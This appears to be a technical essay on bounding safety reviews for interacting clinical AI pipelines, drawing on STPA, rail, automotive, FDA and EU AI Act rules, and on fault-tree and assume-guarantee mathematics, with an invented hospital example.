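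A full diagram of even one hospital would be unreadable, so analysts start with a few controllers and add detail where a hazard requires it. Leveson and Thomas begin an aircraft analysis with three boxes: the pilot, the automation and the physical aircraft. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing this requires slowing down, so they expand the diagram to show reverse thrust, spoilers and wheel brakes. They then expand the wheel brakes to show the brake control unit, and eventually its valves. They leave out the cabin lighting because this hazard doesn't depend on it.

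Analysts also simplify the connections. A command to a drone may pass through a console, a network switch, a radio and a satellite, but the first diagram shows a single arrow. Analysts add sensors and other equipment along the path when they look for causes.

In a clinical AI pipeline, the path between a patient and a model runs through the record store, where values can arrive late, change format or go missing. If the analysts draw this path as one arrow and never expand it, the analysis will leave out the shared store. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how fire spreads between components that are close together. Two models that share a data store are similarly linked, even though neither commands the other.

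### The sepsis-alert loop

The control loop for the sepsis-alert pipeline has these elements:

- **Controller:** the sepsis-alert pipeline. Its process model consists of each patient's latest readings and risk score, and its control algorithm sends an alert when the score passes the threshold.
- **Control action:** the alert, which requires a nurse and a doctor to examine the patient.
- **Controlled process:** the patient's care on the ward, including tests, fluids and antibiotics.
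- **Feedback:** vital signs, test results and treatments, which reach the pipeline through the record store.

The sepsis team controls the pipeline through a second, slower loop above this one. It releases new versions of the model and gets feedback from the recorded outcomes of past patients.

The bed-allocation pipeline forms a second loop. It recommends a ward, staff place the patient there, and later records show how the patient did. Both pipelines act on the patient's care, but neither controls the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that this arrangement can cause coordination problems. Bed placement also determines how often the sepsis pipeline gets new vital signs, so one pipeline affects the quality of the other's feedback. Drawing both loops on one page makes this dependence fairly easy to see, even though neither team has declared a link between the models.

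### Where outside causes enter

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are control actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways this can happen:

1. The controller does not provide an action that is needed.
2. It provides an action that causes a hazard.
3. It provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops a continuous action too soon or continues it for too long.

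The fourth does not apply to a single alert. An example of the second is a false alarm that calls the only free nurse away from another patient who is deteriorating.

STPA analysts keep an unsafe control action on their list even if a safeguard exists against it, because in the worst case the safeguard doesn't work. They would therefore keep a late alert on the list, whatever equipment the monitored unit has.

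The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a correct one might have no effect. Causes from outside the boundary enter the analysis at this step. The aviation examples in the table come from Leveson and Thomas.

| How the cause enters | Aviation example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong feedback | The brake control unit gets no touchdown signal because the wheels slide on a wet runway | The latest vital signs are almost four hours old |
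| Conflicting command from another controller | An earlier command has switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the control unit | An alert calls for closer attention while the bed-allocation pipeline recommends a move to the general ward |
| Disturbance | The brakes work, but a wet runway keeps the aircraft from slowing down | A flu outbreak leaves too few nurses to respond to alerts |
| Flawed input to the process | The hydraulic pressure is too low to apply the brakes | The pharmacy has run out of the right antibiotic |

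The wet runway appears twice because one outside condition can enter a loop in several places. In one accident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the software let pilots use reverse thrust only after it detected signs of a landing, such as spinning wheels. The wheels slid on the wet runway, so the pilots could not activate reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill.

Leveson and Thomas require analysts to explain why a controller had the wrong information. In one of their scenarios, the brakes stay off because no touchdown signal arrives, and they mark it as unfinished until it explains why the signal is missing. The reasons they then add include a wet runway, a crosswind and a failed sensor. They argue that nobody can design a safeguard against bad feedback without knowing why it is bad. This suggests that analysts can stop once the scenario explains enough to design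 a safeguard. The sepsis team needs to explain why the vital signs are old, but probably not why the hospital has so few monitored beds.

### A late alert that begins with a bed

One unsafe control action for the sepsis-alert pipeline is "The pipeline sends the alert more than an hour after the first signs, when a patient is developing sepsis." This action leads to the hazard of an untreated patient. The context, "when a patient is developing sepsis," describes the patient's actual condition because what the pipeline has recorded about the patient belongs in the scenario.

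The following scenario begins in the bed-allocation pipeline:

1. After retraining on records of patients whom staff treated early, the bed-allocation model recommends the general ward for a patient with a fever and a racing pulse.
2. A nurse takes the patient's vital signs at 12:00, and the sepsis score is just below the threshold.
3. The patient's blood pressure starts to fall at 12:30.
4. The sepsis pipeline recalculates the score at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, but it still has only the noon readings, so the score does not change.
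5. The nurse takes new readings at 16:00. The score passes the threshold and the alert goes out, three and a half hours after the first signs.

In the monitored unit, equipment would have recorded the fall within minutes, and the alert could have gone out at 13:00.

The team also derives a constraint from the unsafe control action: the pipeline must send the alert within an hour of the first signs. No model, however accurate, can guarantee that with readings every four hours. The team could have the pipeline request new readings when a borderline score depends on old ones, a change largely within the team's control. It could also ask the bed-allocation team to keep borderline patients in the monitored unit. That would be an interface assumption, and somebody would have to check that the bed-allocation team kept to it.

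The scenario contains a feedback loop, since earlier sepsis alerts are one reason the records look so reassuring. STPA analysts don't have to cut the loop as they would in a fault tree. But they can't use a control structure to predict whether each retraining will delay the alerts further, or by how much, because it isn't a simulation.

### Influence without command

In the same scenario, the bed-allocation team doesn't send sepsis alerts or decide how often nurses take readings. If it sets the boundary of its review by what it controls, it can leave out late alerts, even though its recommendations help cause them.

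Paz argues that regulated companies have an incentive to move functions across organisational boundaries and pass risk on to downstream users. If a company's review covers only what the company controls, outsourcing a step such as data cleaning could also shorten the review. Paz does not measure how often companies do this, but a boundary rule for safety reviews should not reward it.

Part of the answer is that STPA starts with losses, and these can affect any stakeholder. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off until enough tow trucks arrived. The company controlled the device but not the ferries. If it had counted ferry passengers among its stakeholders,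 "the car cannot be driven when it needs to move" would have been a hazard inside its boundary. The bed-allocation team can likewise include deaths from late sepsis treatment among its losses and "a deteriorating patient is measured too rarely" among its hazards.

The Eclipse glossary covers hazards that a team cannot control. These hazards may be out of scope, but the team should still document them, because somebody else may need to manage the risk and the team may be able to make the resulting loss less severe. The documentation only helps if it reaches someone who can act on it.

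Leveson and Thomas point out that any system can be part of a larger one. The sepsis and bed-allocation teams can each keep a narrow boundary while the hospital draws a wider one around both. In the wider analysis, each pipeline may be a single component, and a condition that one team needs the other to meet becomes a constraint that the hospital assigns to someone.

Leveson and Thomas retell an aircraft example from two specialists at the US Federal Aviation Administration that shows why neither team can do this alone. Several systems use a signal that means "flaps extended". The flap engineers could start calculating it from the position of the cockpit lever instead of the flaps themselves. The interface description would stay the same, but if the hydraulics failed, the lever could move while the flaps did not. The specialists conclude that the engineers who design the receiving systems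 have to assess such a change, because the flap engineers don't know how others use the signal. The hospital's record store has the same weakness. If "time of blood test" changed from when the nurse took the sample to when the laboratory released the result, only the sepsis team could tell how that would affect its alerts.

The widest analysis also includes suppliers, managers and regulators as controllers. Leveson and Thomas model rules, procedures and reports as control actions and feedback. They expect this part of the diagram to change little between projects, so an industry could reuse much of it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) also extends the control structure beyond people's use of an algorithm to the wider set of processes that keep it safe.

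A higher-level analysis still needs someone with authority to act on it. The hospital's director can require the bed-allocation team to keep borderline patients in the monitored unit. If an outside company supplies the bed-allocation model to many hospitals, the director can refuse to use it or negotiate a contract, but cannot order the company to change how it trains the model.

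## What standards and law require for causes outside the reviewed part

Train operators, carmakers and hospitals often depend on products they cannot require anyone to change. Regulators and standards bodies have therefore written rules for hazards whose causes lie outside the part under review. Most of these rules let reviewers stop at the part's boundary if they document their assumptions about what lies outside it. The rules differ on whether anyone responsible for what lies outside must agree to those assumptions.

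### Transferring a hazard on the railways

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* governs how companies in the EU assess the risks of changing a railway. The company responsible for the change, called the proposer, starts by defining the system under assessment. The definition must cover the "system boundary including other interacting systems", the physical and functional interfaces, and the "assumptions that determine the limits for the risk assessment". Interfaces include points where companies work together during operation and maintenance, so an arrangement between two companies about who inspects a signal is an interface even if their equipment isn't physically connected.

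However narrowly the proposer defines the system, it must also manage the risks that arise when the changed system becomes part of the wider railway network.

A company may find that it needs a safety measure that it can't put in place itself. It can then transfer the hazard:

1. The company tells another relevant company about the hazard and the safety requirement that goes with it.
2. The two look for a solution together.
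3. The receiving company evaluates the risk.
4. Everyone concerned agrees on the solution.

The first company may not treat the hazard as controlled until the last two steps are complete. It keeps the hazard in its hazard record, which lists each hazard with its origin, the related safety measures and assumptions, and the company responsible for controlling it.

The proposer must also document the results of each phase, show that the safety requirements are met, and list all assumptions relevant to integration, operation or maintenance. An independent assessment body examines the process and its results. The proposer then declares in writing that all identified hazards are controlled to an acceptable level.

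The rail regulation does not apply to hospitals, but applying its procedure to the invented hospital shows what it would add. The sepsis team knows that four-hourly readings on the general ward can delay alerts, but it cannot move patients. Under the rail procedure, emailing the bed-allocation team would not close the hazard. The sepsis team could not declare the hazard controlled until the bed-allocation team had evaluated the risk of placing a borderline patient on the general ward and agreed to a remedy.

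The regulation also requires anyone who discovers an inadequate measure to tell the proposer, who must tell the company that implements it. That company must then warn everyone affected, including users of the same measure in other systems, "as far as known by the actor". This limit would matter for AI models with undeclared consumers, because the company may not know they exist.

Not every change triggers the full process. If a change affects safety, the proposer judges whether it is significant by considering six things:

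- the worst credible consequence of a failure
- how novel the change is
- how complex it is
- whether the company can monitor it and intervene
- whether the company can reverse it
- recent safety-related changes to the same system that did not count as significant by themselves

The last criterion would suit retrained models. Six retrainings in a row could change the sepsis scores a lot, even if each one changed them very little. A team that compared each version only with the one before would miss the total change.

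For a change that is not significant, the regulation requires only a documented justification. The EU rail agency's *Clarification note on safe integration* (ERA, 2022) is stricter and states that companies must show the safe integration of a new or modified element "regardless of the significance of that change". Applied to the hospital, this would mean checking after every retraining that the new model still works safely with the store, the ward and the other pipeline.

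### Application conditions for signalling equipment

A manufacturer of signalling equipment often doesn't know where its customers will install it. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, deals with this through safety-related application conditions, which are rules that users have to follow for the manufacturer's safety case to hold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An application condition might require a technician to test a relay once a year, or limit the equipment to a certain temperature range.

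Under the 2003 edition, the safety case for a larger system has to account for every application condition in the safety cases of its parts. Either the larger system fulfils the condition, or its builder adds it to the conditions in the larger system's own safety case. This prevents a condition from being lost between two documents, but the supplier can still pass it to the builder, who passes it to the railway company, which passes it to a maintenance crew that has no time to do the test.

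The rail regulation makes this less likely. Since a 2015 amendment, it has set numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours. For the risk to count as acceptable, the system must meet the target, and the application conditions must be recorded in the hazard record and then passed to whoever is responsible for demonstrating safe integration, through the same transfer procedure.

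*EN 50129* (2026), published by CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. It applies both to generic products and to systems built for a specific use. A sepsis model sold to many hospitals would resemble a generic product. Its developer could set an application condition that vital signs be no more than an hour old, and each hospital would have to check whether its wards could meet it.

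The regulation also says that if a failure does not lead directly to an accident, a company may use a less demanding target for the equipment, provided it demonstrates that barriers outside the system keep the overall level of safety the same. By the same rule, a sepsis team that wanted to tolerate some late alerts because of the equipment in the monitored unit would have to show that the affected patients were in that unit.

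### Assumptions about a vehicle that does not exist yet

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, starts from the item, a system or combination of systems that provides a vehicle function such as braking. Engineers define the item's boundary, its interfaces and their assumptions about how it interacts with the rest of the car. Under the 2018 edition, they are expected to consider both what the item needs from other systems and how its behaviour affects them. Applied to the hospital, this would require the bed-allocation team to ask how its recommendations affect the sepsis pipeline, as well as whether it receives good data.

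Suppliers often develop parts before they have a customer. ISO 26262 allows this for what it calls a "safety element out of context", a safety-related element that engineers develop without a specific item in mind. A chip maker, for example, might design a processor for brakes. It assumes what safety requirements a carmaker will place on the chip and what the rest of the car will provide, such as a separate circuit that cuts the power if the processor freezes. It then documents the assumed requirements and designs the chip to meet them.

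The supplier's work shows only that the chip is suitable if the supplier's assumptions are true, so the carmaker has to establish that they hold in its own vehicle. If the vehicle lacks a circuit that the supplier assumed, the engineers analyse the difference and change the chip or the car where necessary. Two suppliers may also rely on each other's promises. Whether their separate conclusions can then be combined is a question of logic, and inspecting the documents does not answer it.

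This works well when an engineer can compare an assumption with a circuit diagram. A model's developer might assume that the hospital's patients resemble those in the training data. Checking that assumption takes records and statistics, and the answer can change after installation as the patients change or the model's alerts alter the records.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses AI elements in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires. It covers hardware and design faults, as well as "output insufficiencies", in which an AI element's output is not good enough for its task.

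The specification also covers interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle if they can directly or indirectly affect the vehicle's safety. A remote service that warns cars about ice on the road would therefore be relevant, even though no carmaker had installed it. The practical difficulty is that a carmaker that depends on such a service still needs information from the company that runs it.

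ISO has also considered more detailed rules in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, a proposed set of general requirements. ISO's record has listed the proposal as abandoned (stage code 00.98) since March 2026, although the work could return under a different number.

### Functions outside a medical device review

Medical products often combine functions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews with others that it does not. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) gives the example of a product with three functions: storing, transferring and analysing data. If FDA reviews only the analysis, the guidance calls that the device function under review and calls storage and transfer "other functions".

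The manufacturer should separate the reviewed function from the others as far as possible, for example by dividing code and data. It then considers whether each of the other functions affects the safety or effectiveness of the reviewed one, and whether that effect could be harmful. The guidance suggests asking whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation, and whether the two share code, memory, a processor or a screen. If both hospital pipelines belonged to one product, asking these questions would probably draw the manufacturer's attention to the shared record store.

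The evidence depends on the answer:

- **The effect could be harmful.** The application to FDA describes the other function, includes the risk in the hazard analysis, and reports the safeguards and tests.
- **The effect is helpful.** The application covers it only if the manufacturer wants credit for it in the product's labelling. The manufacturer also confirms that a failure of the helpful function would do no harm.
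- **There is no effect.** The application needs no documentation of the other function, but the manufacturer keeps its reasoning on file, and inspectors can ask to see it.

The last category is useful because, unlike the diamond in a fault tree, it records why the manufacturer excluded something.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a product diagnoses brain injury from electrical signals in the brain and an electronic questionnaire. FDA would not evaluate the questionnaire, but the manufacturer would have to show that it limits inaccurate answers and that the algorithm can detect those that could affect its performance. In another example, an app transfers records from a cosmetic device to online storage but cannot transmit anything during treatment. The manufacturer can leave the app out of its submission to FDA because the design prevents the app from affecting the treatment.

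The sepsis team could follow the questionnaire example by leaving the nurses' measurements outside its review and demonstrating that its pipeline recognises old readings and handles them safely. This would be easier than demonstrating the quality of every reading in the hospital, but it would not cover readings that are recent, plausible and wrong.

The guidance is not legally binding, and it concerns functions within one product. Its main questions are about how other functions affect the one under review, not the reverse. A sepsis review that followed it would consider whether bed placement delays alerts, but could leave out how alerts affect the bed-allocation model's training records. The item definition in ISO 26262 is broader in this respect.

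When a manufacturer modifies another function, it should assess whether the change could significantly affect the reviewed one. If the effect could be harmful, the manufacturer uses further FDA guidance to decide whether it needs a new application. A gradual change in patient records would not prompt this assessment, because nobody has modified a function. A later safeguard is the manufacturer's duty to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, even if it isn't certain which function was responsible.

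FDA also acknowledges that an approved product may contain functions the agency has not assessed. It intends to make the extent of its assessment clear in its decision summary, so that a hospital can at least see what the review covered.

### Safety requirements for a machine-learning component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, from setting the scope through data, training and testing to deployment.

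In the first stage, developers take the safety requirements from an analysis of the surrounding system. They also need descriptions of that system, its operating environment and the component's role. They work out which requirements the component must satisfy and translate them into properties of a model. For example, "the alert goes out within an hour of the first signs" might become a minimum share of sepsis cases in each patient group that the model must detect from readings of a specified age.

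The remaining stages produce evidence that the data, the trained model and the deployed component meet those requirements. This division is reasonable, since machine learning specialists can't analyse a whole hospital each time they train a model. But the result depends on the earlier analysis. If the hospital's analysts overlooked the bed-allocation pipeline, the sepsis team could follow AMLAS carefully and complete a safety case for a model whose alerts still come too late.

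AMLAS reduces this risk at deployment. The developers consider how the component behaves within the larger system, including when its inputs are wrong, and plan checks that key assumptions still hold in operation. A check on how old the vital-sign readings are could reveal that more and more sepsis patients were on the general ward. The developers would then have to raise the problem with the people responsible for the wider system. York's researchers have also published a companion method, SACE, for building the safety case for the whole autonomous system.

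### Feedback loops and suppliers under the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developers must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, which the Act describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with appropriate measures.

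It is unclear how far the second duty applies in the hospital. The sepsis model stays the same between retrainings, so its developers could argue that each retraining produces a new version and that no version continues to learn. A regulator could reply that the loop works the same way whether the model learns every second or every six months. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the Act does not define "continue to learn". The duty also focuses on a system's own later inputs, while some of the sepsis pipeline's influence goes through the bed-allocation model. The general duty about interaction with other systems seems to fit that influence better.

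Article 25 allocates duties along the supply chain. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has most of the obligations. A hospital can become the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless that provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

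Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, services or components to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models are exempt.

This agreement would help the sepsis team deal with a company that cleaned its data. It would probably not help with an outside company that supplied the bed-allocation model, because that model is not a component of the sepsis pipeline. The Act also requires providers to document how a high-risk system interacts with other systems and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems after release. Meeting these duties could reveal the link, but the duties would not oblige the bed-allocation company to change anything.

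The main duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards providers need were late. Articles 15(4) and 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of EU product law, a category that includes many medical devices.

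Under the amendment, breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now lead to fines, which gives suppliers a stronger reason to cooperate. The amendment also requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already provide equal or better protection. In those cases, the Commission can limit the application of several articles, including 15 and 25. Developers of a sepsis model that counts as a medical device may therefore find some of their duties in medical device law instead.

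A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment under the Act. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. The first assessment therefore needs to cover the retraining process and its possible effects on other systems, since later versions may not trigger another one.

### Who records, accepts and checks an assumption

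| Rule | Who records the assumption | Who must accept it | Who checks it | What reopens the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rail regulation | The proposer, in the hazard record and supporting documents | The company that takes over the hazard, with everyone concerned | An independent assessment body | A significant change, a new hazard or an inadequate safety measure |
| EN 50129 | The manufacturer, in its safety case | The builder of the larger system, which fulfils the condition or carries it forward | An independent safety assessor | A change to the equipment or its application |
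| ISO 26262, element out of context | The supplier | The company that integrates the element | The integrating company, with independent review for the more critical functions | A mismatch with the vehicle, or a later change |
| FDA guidance | The manufacturer | Nobody outside the company | FDA, through the application or an inspection | A change to another function that could significantly affect the reviewed one |
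| AMLAS | The component's developers, in the safety case | No separate acceptance | Reviewers of the safety case, and checks in operation | A failed assumption or unexpected behaviour |
| EU AI Act | The provider, in technical documentation and supplier agreements | Suppliers agree to provide information and help, but need not accept a safety condition | The provider or an outside certifier, depending on the system | A substantial modification, or a risk found after release |

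All of these rules require a written record, so they differ more in who has to accept the assumption. A condition in the sepsis team's own files has no effect if the bed-allocation team has never read it. The rail regulation requires the company that takes over a hazard to evaluate it and agree, while ISO 26262 requires a carmaker to compare the supplier's assumptions with an actual vehicle.

The rules also rely heavily on someone noticing a change, which is easier with a new brake controller than with records that drift over several years. For linked AI pipelines, triggers that include checks during operation are stronger, because the link can become more dangerous even when neither team changes its software.

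### Conditions that nobody can meet

A rule can require a company to pass on an assumption without ensuring that the recipient can meet it. Suppose the sepsis team asks the bed-allocation team to keep every borderline patient in the monitored unit. The bed-allocation team can agree in writing, but it can't comply on a typical winter day, when there are 20 such patients and the unit has 12 beds.

The rail regulation offers the clearest protection against this. The requirements a proposer assigns to other companies must not exceed "the scope of their responsibility and domain of control". The receiving company has to evaluate the risk before the hazard counts as controlled, which gives it a chance to count the beds. If the companies can't agree, the proposer has to find a solution.

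Even so, the regulation cannot guarantee that a company is able to do what it promises. A company may formally control a task but lack the staff or equipment to carry it out, and it may agree anyway because it wants the contract. The independent assessors might notice this, but the proposer decides how to take their conclusions into account and may disagree with them if it justifies and documents its reasons.

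EN 50129 offers less protection by itself, because a builder can pass an application condition to the next company without first showing that the company can meet it. ISO 26262 is stronger at integration, because a carmaker that finds a false assumption can change its own vehicle or refuse the part. A hospital that buys two finished AI products has fewer options, since it may be unable to change either.

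The FDA guidance avoids much of the problem by requiring the manufacturer to show that the reviewed function can tolerate the other functions. But manufacturers can also put limitations and warnings in the labelling, which may pass a condition to the user. "Use only with readings less than an hour old" would be clear and truthful but useless on a ward where nurses take readings every four hours. The AI Act has a similar weakness. Hospitals have to follow the provider's instructions for use, but a supplier agreement about information does not establish that a ward can comply.

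The model's tests under AMLAS would reveal a requirement that the model could not possibly meet, but AMLAS has no comparable test for a condition that another team must maintain.

Under the rail procedure, the hazard in the 12-bed example would stay open and assigned to the sepsis team. The team could then ask for a smaller group of patients to stay in the monitored unit, arrange extra readings for the others, or have its pipeline request new readings when a borderline score is based on old ones. If it chose extra readings, the ward managers would have to confirm that they had enough nurses to take them.

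## Mathematical conditions for analysing one part alone

After two teams have reviewed their own parts and accepted each other's conditions, someone still has to decide whether the two reviews together cover the whole system. Reliability engineers, nuclear risk analysts and computer scientists have each worked out a mathematical condition that helps with this decision. A fourth condition, from control theory, concerns errors that travel around a loop. Machine-learning researchers have extended it to models that retrain on data they have influenced. The hospital figures in the calculations below are invented.

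### Branches that share no events

An analyst can sometimes analyse one branch of a fault tree separately and put the result back into the tree as a single number. Dutuit and Rauzy (1996), in *A linear-time algorithm to find modules of fault trees*, call such a branch a module. None of a module's basic events may occur anywhere else in the tree. Their algorithm finds the modules in time proportional to the tree's size, so it is fast even for very large trees.

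Suppose that on any given day each hospital pipeline has a 0.01 chance of a private fault, and that a fault in the shared record store, with a chance of 0.001, brings down both. The chance that both pipelines fail on the same day depends on how the analyst treats the store:

1. Each pipeline fails with a probability of 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. The subtraction removes the case where both faults occur, which the sum counts twice.
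2. An analyst who treats the pipelines as independent multiplies 0.01099 by itself and gets about 0.00012.
3. In fact, the store alone brings down both pipelines with a probability of 0.001. If the store works, two private faults coincide with a probability of about 0.0001. The correct figure is about 0.0011, nine times higher.

The error grows as the teams improve their own work. If both cut their rate of private faults to 0.001, the calculation that assumes independence gives about 0.000004, while the true figure falls only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. The hospital's risk would then be about 250 times what the two reviews suggested.

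Neither pipeline is a module here, because "store fault" appears in both branches. But the analyst can rewrite "(sepsis fault or store fault) and (bed fault or store fault)" as the equivalent "store fault or (sepsis fault and bed fault)". Each event now occurs once, so each team's private faults form a module that the team can analyse alone. The store becomes a separate branch, and somebody must take responsibility for it.

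The test for a module compares the names of events, so it works only if the teams use the same names. If the sepsis team writes "late blood result" and the bed-allocation team writes "old laboratory value", an algorithm will treat one fault as two. The probability calculation also requires the remaining events to be independent, and events with different names may not be. Two models trained on the same two years of records might both misjudge a new kind of patient, even though their fault trees share no events. *Identification of independent modules in fault trees which contain dependent basic events* (2004) deals with trees in which analysts already know about such dependences, but in AI pipelines, finding the dependences is usually harder than analysing them.

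### Systems that support each other

A module also needs a branch that ends, and some branches in nuclear plants do not, because the systems that keep the plant running depend on one another. Service water cools the electrical equipment, and the pumps for the service water need electricity. *An analytic solution for a fault tree with circular logics* (Lim and Jang, 2007) defines this circular logic as an endless circulation of supporting relations.

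A simplified version has only two rules:

- Power fails if the electrical hardware breaks, or if the water fails and the backup cooling fails too.
- Water fails if a pump breaks, or if power fails.

An analyst building a fault tree for a power failure lists two possible causes, broken electrical hardware and the loss of both water and backup cooling. The water may have failed because a pump broke or because power failed. Power failure is now among its own causes, so the analyst has to expand it again, which leads back to the water, and the tree never ends.

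The analyst can solve this by deleting the repeated branch, which adds nothing. It describes a power failure caused by an earlier one, and the earlier failure must have had some other cause, which is already in the tree. In the remaining tree, power fails only if the electrical hardware breaks, or if a pump and the backup cooling both break. If each of the three has a 0.01 chance of breaking, the probability of a power failure is about 0.0101.

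Cutting the loop in the wrong place gives a different answer. An analyst who assumes that the water has failed gets "the electrical hardware or the backup cooling breaks", which has a probability of about 0.0199, almost twice the correct figure. An analyst who assumes that the water always works gets 0.01, which is close to the correct figure but leaves out the case where both the pump and the backup cooling break. The analysis then gives no reason to maintain the backup.

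Yang, Han and Jin, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, found the first kind of mistake when they compared methods on a sample calculation of core damage for a CANDU reactor. The support systems in their model formed five loops. In one accident sequence, the correct combination of faults included a hardware failure in the instrument air system, which caused the service water to fail. The hand-cut trees omitted the hardware failure, so they showed the service water failing without a cause. Yang and colleagues call such results "nonsense cut sets", a cut set being a combination of faults that is enough to cause the failure. The mistake also made the water backup look more important than it was and the electrical hardware less important, which could send maintenance staff to the wrong equipment. They add that cutting by hand does not always cause such mistakes,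 since the outcome depends on how the systems are connected.

Two methods gave identical, exact results in this comparison. In the iterative method, analysts first assume that the systems do not depend on each other, then put each result into the others' equations and repeat until nothing changes, which takes two rounds in the simplified example. The other method, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built into its software, expands the tree from the top and deletes any branch in which a system reappears among its own causes. In *Method based on directed graph and binary decision diagram*, Yuan and Huifang use a different approach to solve a nuclear case and a harder, non-linear case from the reliability analyst Vaurio.

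Cutting loops by hand is still a lot of work in a real plant. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013) reports that breaking every loop in one model required about seventy new or modified links to support systems. Jung and Han warn in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops* (2005) that inconsistent cuts could be a major source of uncertainty in the analysis. Two teams that each cut a loop at their own boundary could easily make inconsistent cuts, because neither sees the other's.

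The deletion rule depends on the unstated assumption that the plant starts with everything running. If power and water are both off and the backup cooling is broken, neither system can restart without the other, so both stay off even though the electrical hardware and the pump work. The two rules allow this state as well as the running one, so the analyst has to assume a working start to rule it out.

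The rule fits AI pipelines less well because it ignores time. The sepsis model's scores this year depend partly on records that its alerts changed last year. A tree without dates would contain "scores too low because scores were too low", and deleting that branch would remove the hazard that the hospital most needs to examine. Giving each version of the model its own events avoids this problem. Version 3 then depends on records made under version 2, which depend on records made under version 1, and the tree ends with the records from before the first alert. But the tree gains a layer with every retraining, and because each event is still either true or false, there is no obvious way to represent a score that drifts by half a point a year.

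### Promises that depend on each other

Engineers who prove software correct have met the same circularity in a different form. Suppose that the two hospital teams make these promises:

- The sepsis team promises timely alerts, as long as borderline patients have recent readings.
- The bed-allocation team promises borderline patients a monitored bed, and therefore recent readings, as long as alerts are timely. Late alerts would fill the monitored unit with patients who are already gravely ill.

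The two promises do not guarantee that alerts will be timely and readings recent. Each team's promise applies only if the other team meets a condition, so if neither condition is met, both promises hold even in a hospital where every alert is late and every reading is old.

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) use two programs to show when promises that depend on each other can be combined. One program repeatedly copies the value of *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Both values start at 0. The first program keeps *c* at 0 as long as *d* is 0, and the second keeps *d* at 0 as long as *c* is 0, so it is correct to conclude that both are always 0. The same reasoning fails if "is always 0" is replaced with "eventually becomes 1". The first program ensures that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* does, and the second ensures that *d* eventually becomes 1 if *c* does,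 but both values stay at 0 for ever.

The difference is in how each promise can fail. "Always 0" can fail only at a particular moment, when one of the programs first writes another value. That program's promise rules this out, because the other program would still be keeping its own promise at that moment. "Eventually 1" has no such moment, because the 1 could always come later. Computer scientists call "always 0" a safety property, a technical term unrelated to injuries, which means that it can become false only through a violation at a particular moment.

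The starting values matter too. If *c* starts at 0 and *d* at 1, the programs end with two zeros or two ones, depending on which copies first.

Abadi and Lamport build the start and the delay into the meaning of a promise: the guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. If the assumption holds for the first *n* steps, the guarantee holds for the first *n* + 1. For the hospital, with one step per hour, the argument then runs as follows:

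1. With *n* = 0, nobody has assumed anything yet, so both guarantees must hold in the first hour. This is the starting condition.
2. If both guarantees have held through hour 5, both assumptions have held through hour 5 as well.
3. Each team's guarantee must therefore hold through hour 6, and the same reasoning covers hour 7 and every hour after it.

*Composing Specifications*, published two years earlier, stated the promise as "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". Under that version, a system could break its guarantee first and still satisfy the promise if its surroundings broke the assumption later.

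They also require that the guarantees together imply each assumption, and illustrate this with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One process subtracts *b* from *a* whenever *a* is larger, and a second process subtracts *a* from *b* whenever *b* is larger. With 12 and 8, the first process leaves 4 and 8, the second leaves 4 and 4, and the answer is 4. In a more realistic version, the first process copies *b* and subtracts the copy a moment later, when *b* might have changed. The copy is safe to use only if *b* never changes while *a* is larger. The second process never changes *b* at such a time, so the engineer can rely on that fact to check the first process without examining the rest of the second. A sepsis model that uses stored readings similarly assumes that the patient's condition stays the same until the next reading, but nothing guarantees this.

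Under the theorem, teams can use a claim in this kind of circular reasoning only if it is worded so that any failure happens at a definite time. "Every patient with sepsis will get an alert within an hour of the first signs" meets this condition, but it no longer does if the deadline is replaced with "eventually". "The patients resemble those in the training data" needs a number and a date before anyone can say when it stopped being true.

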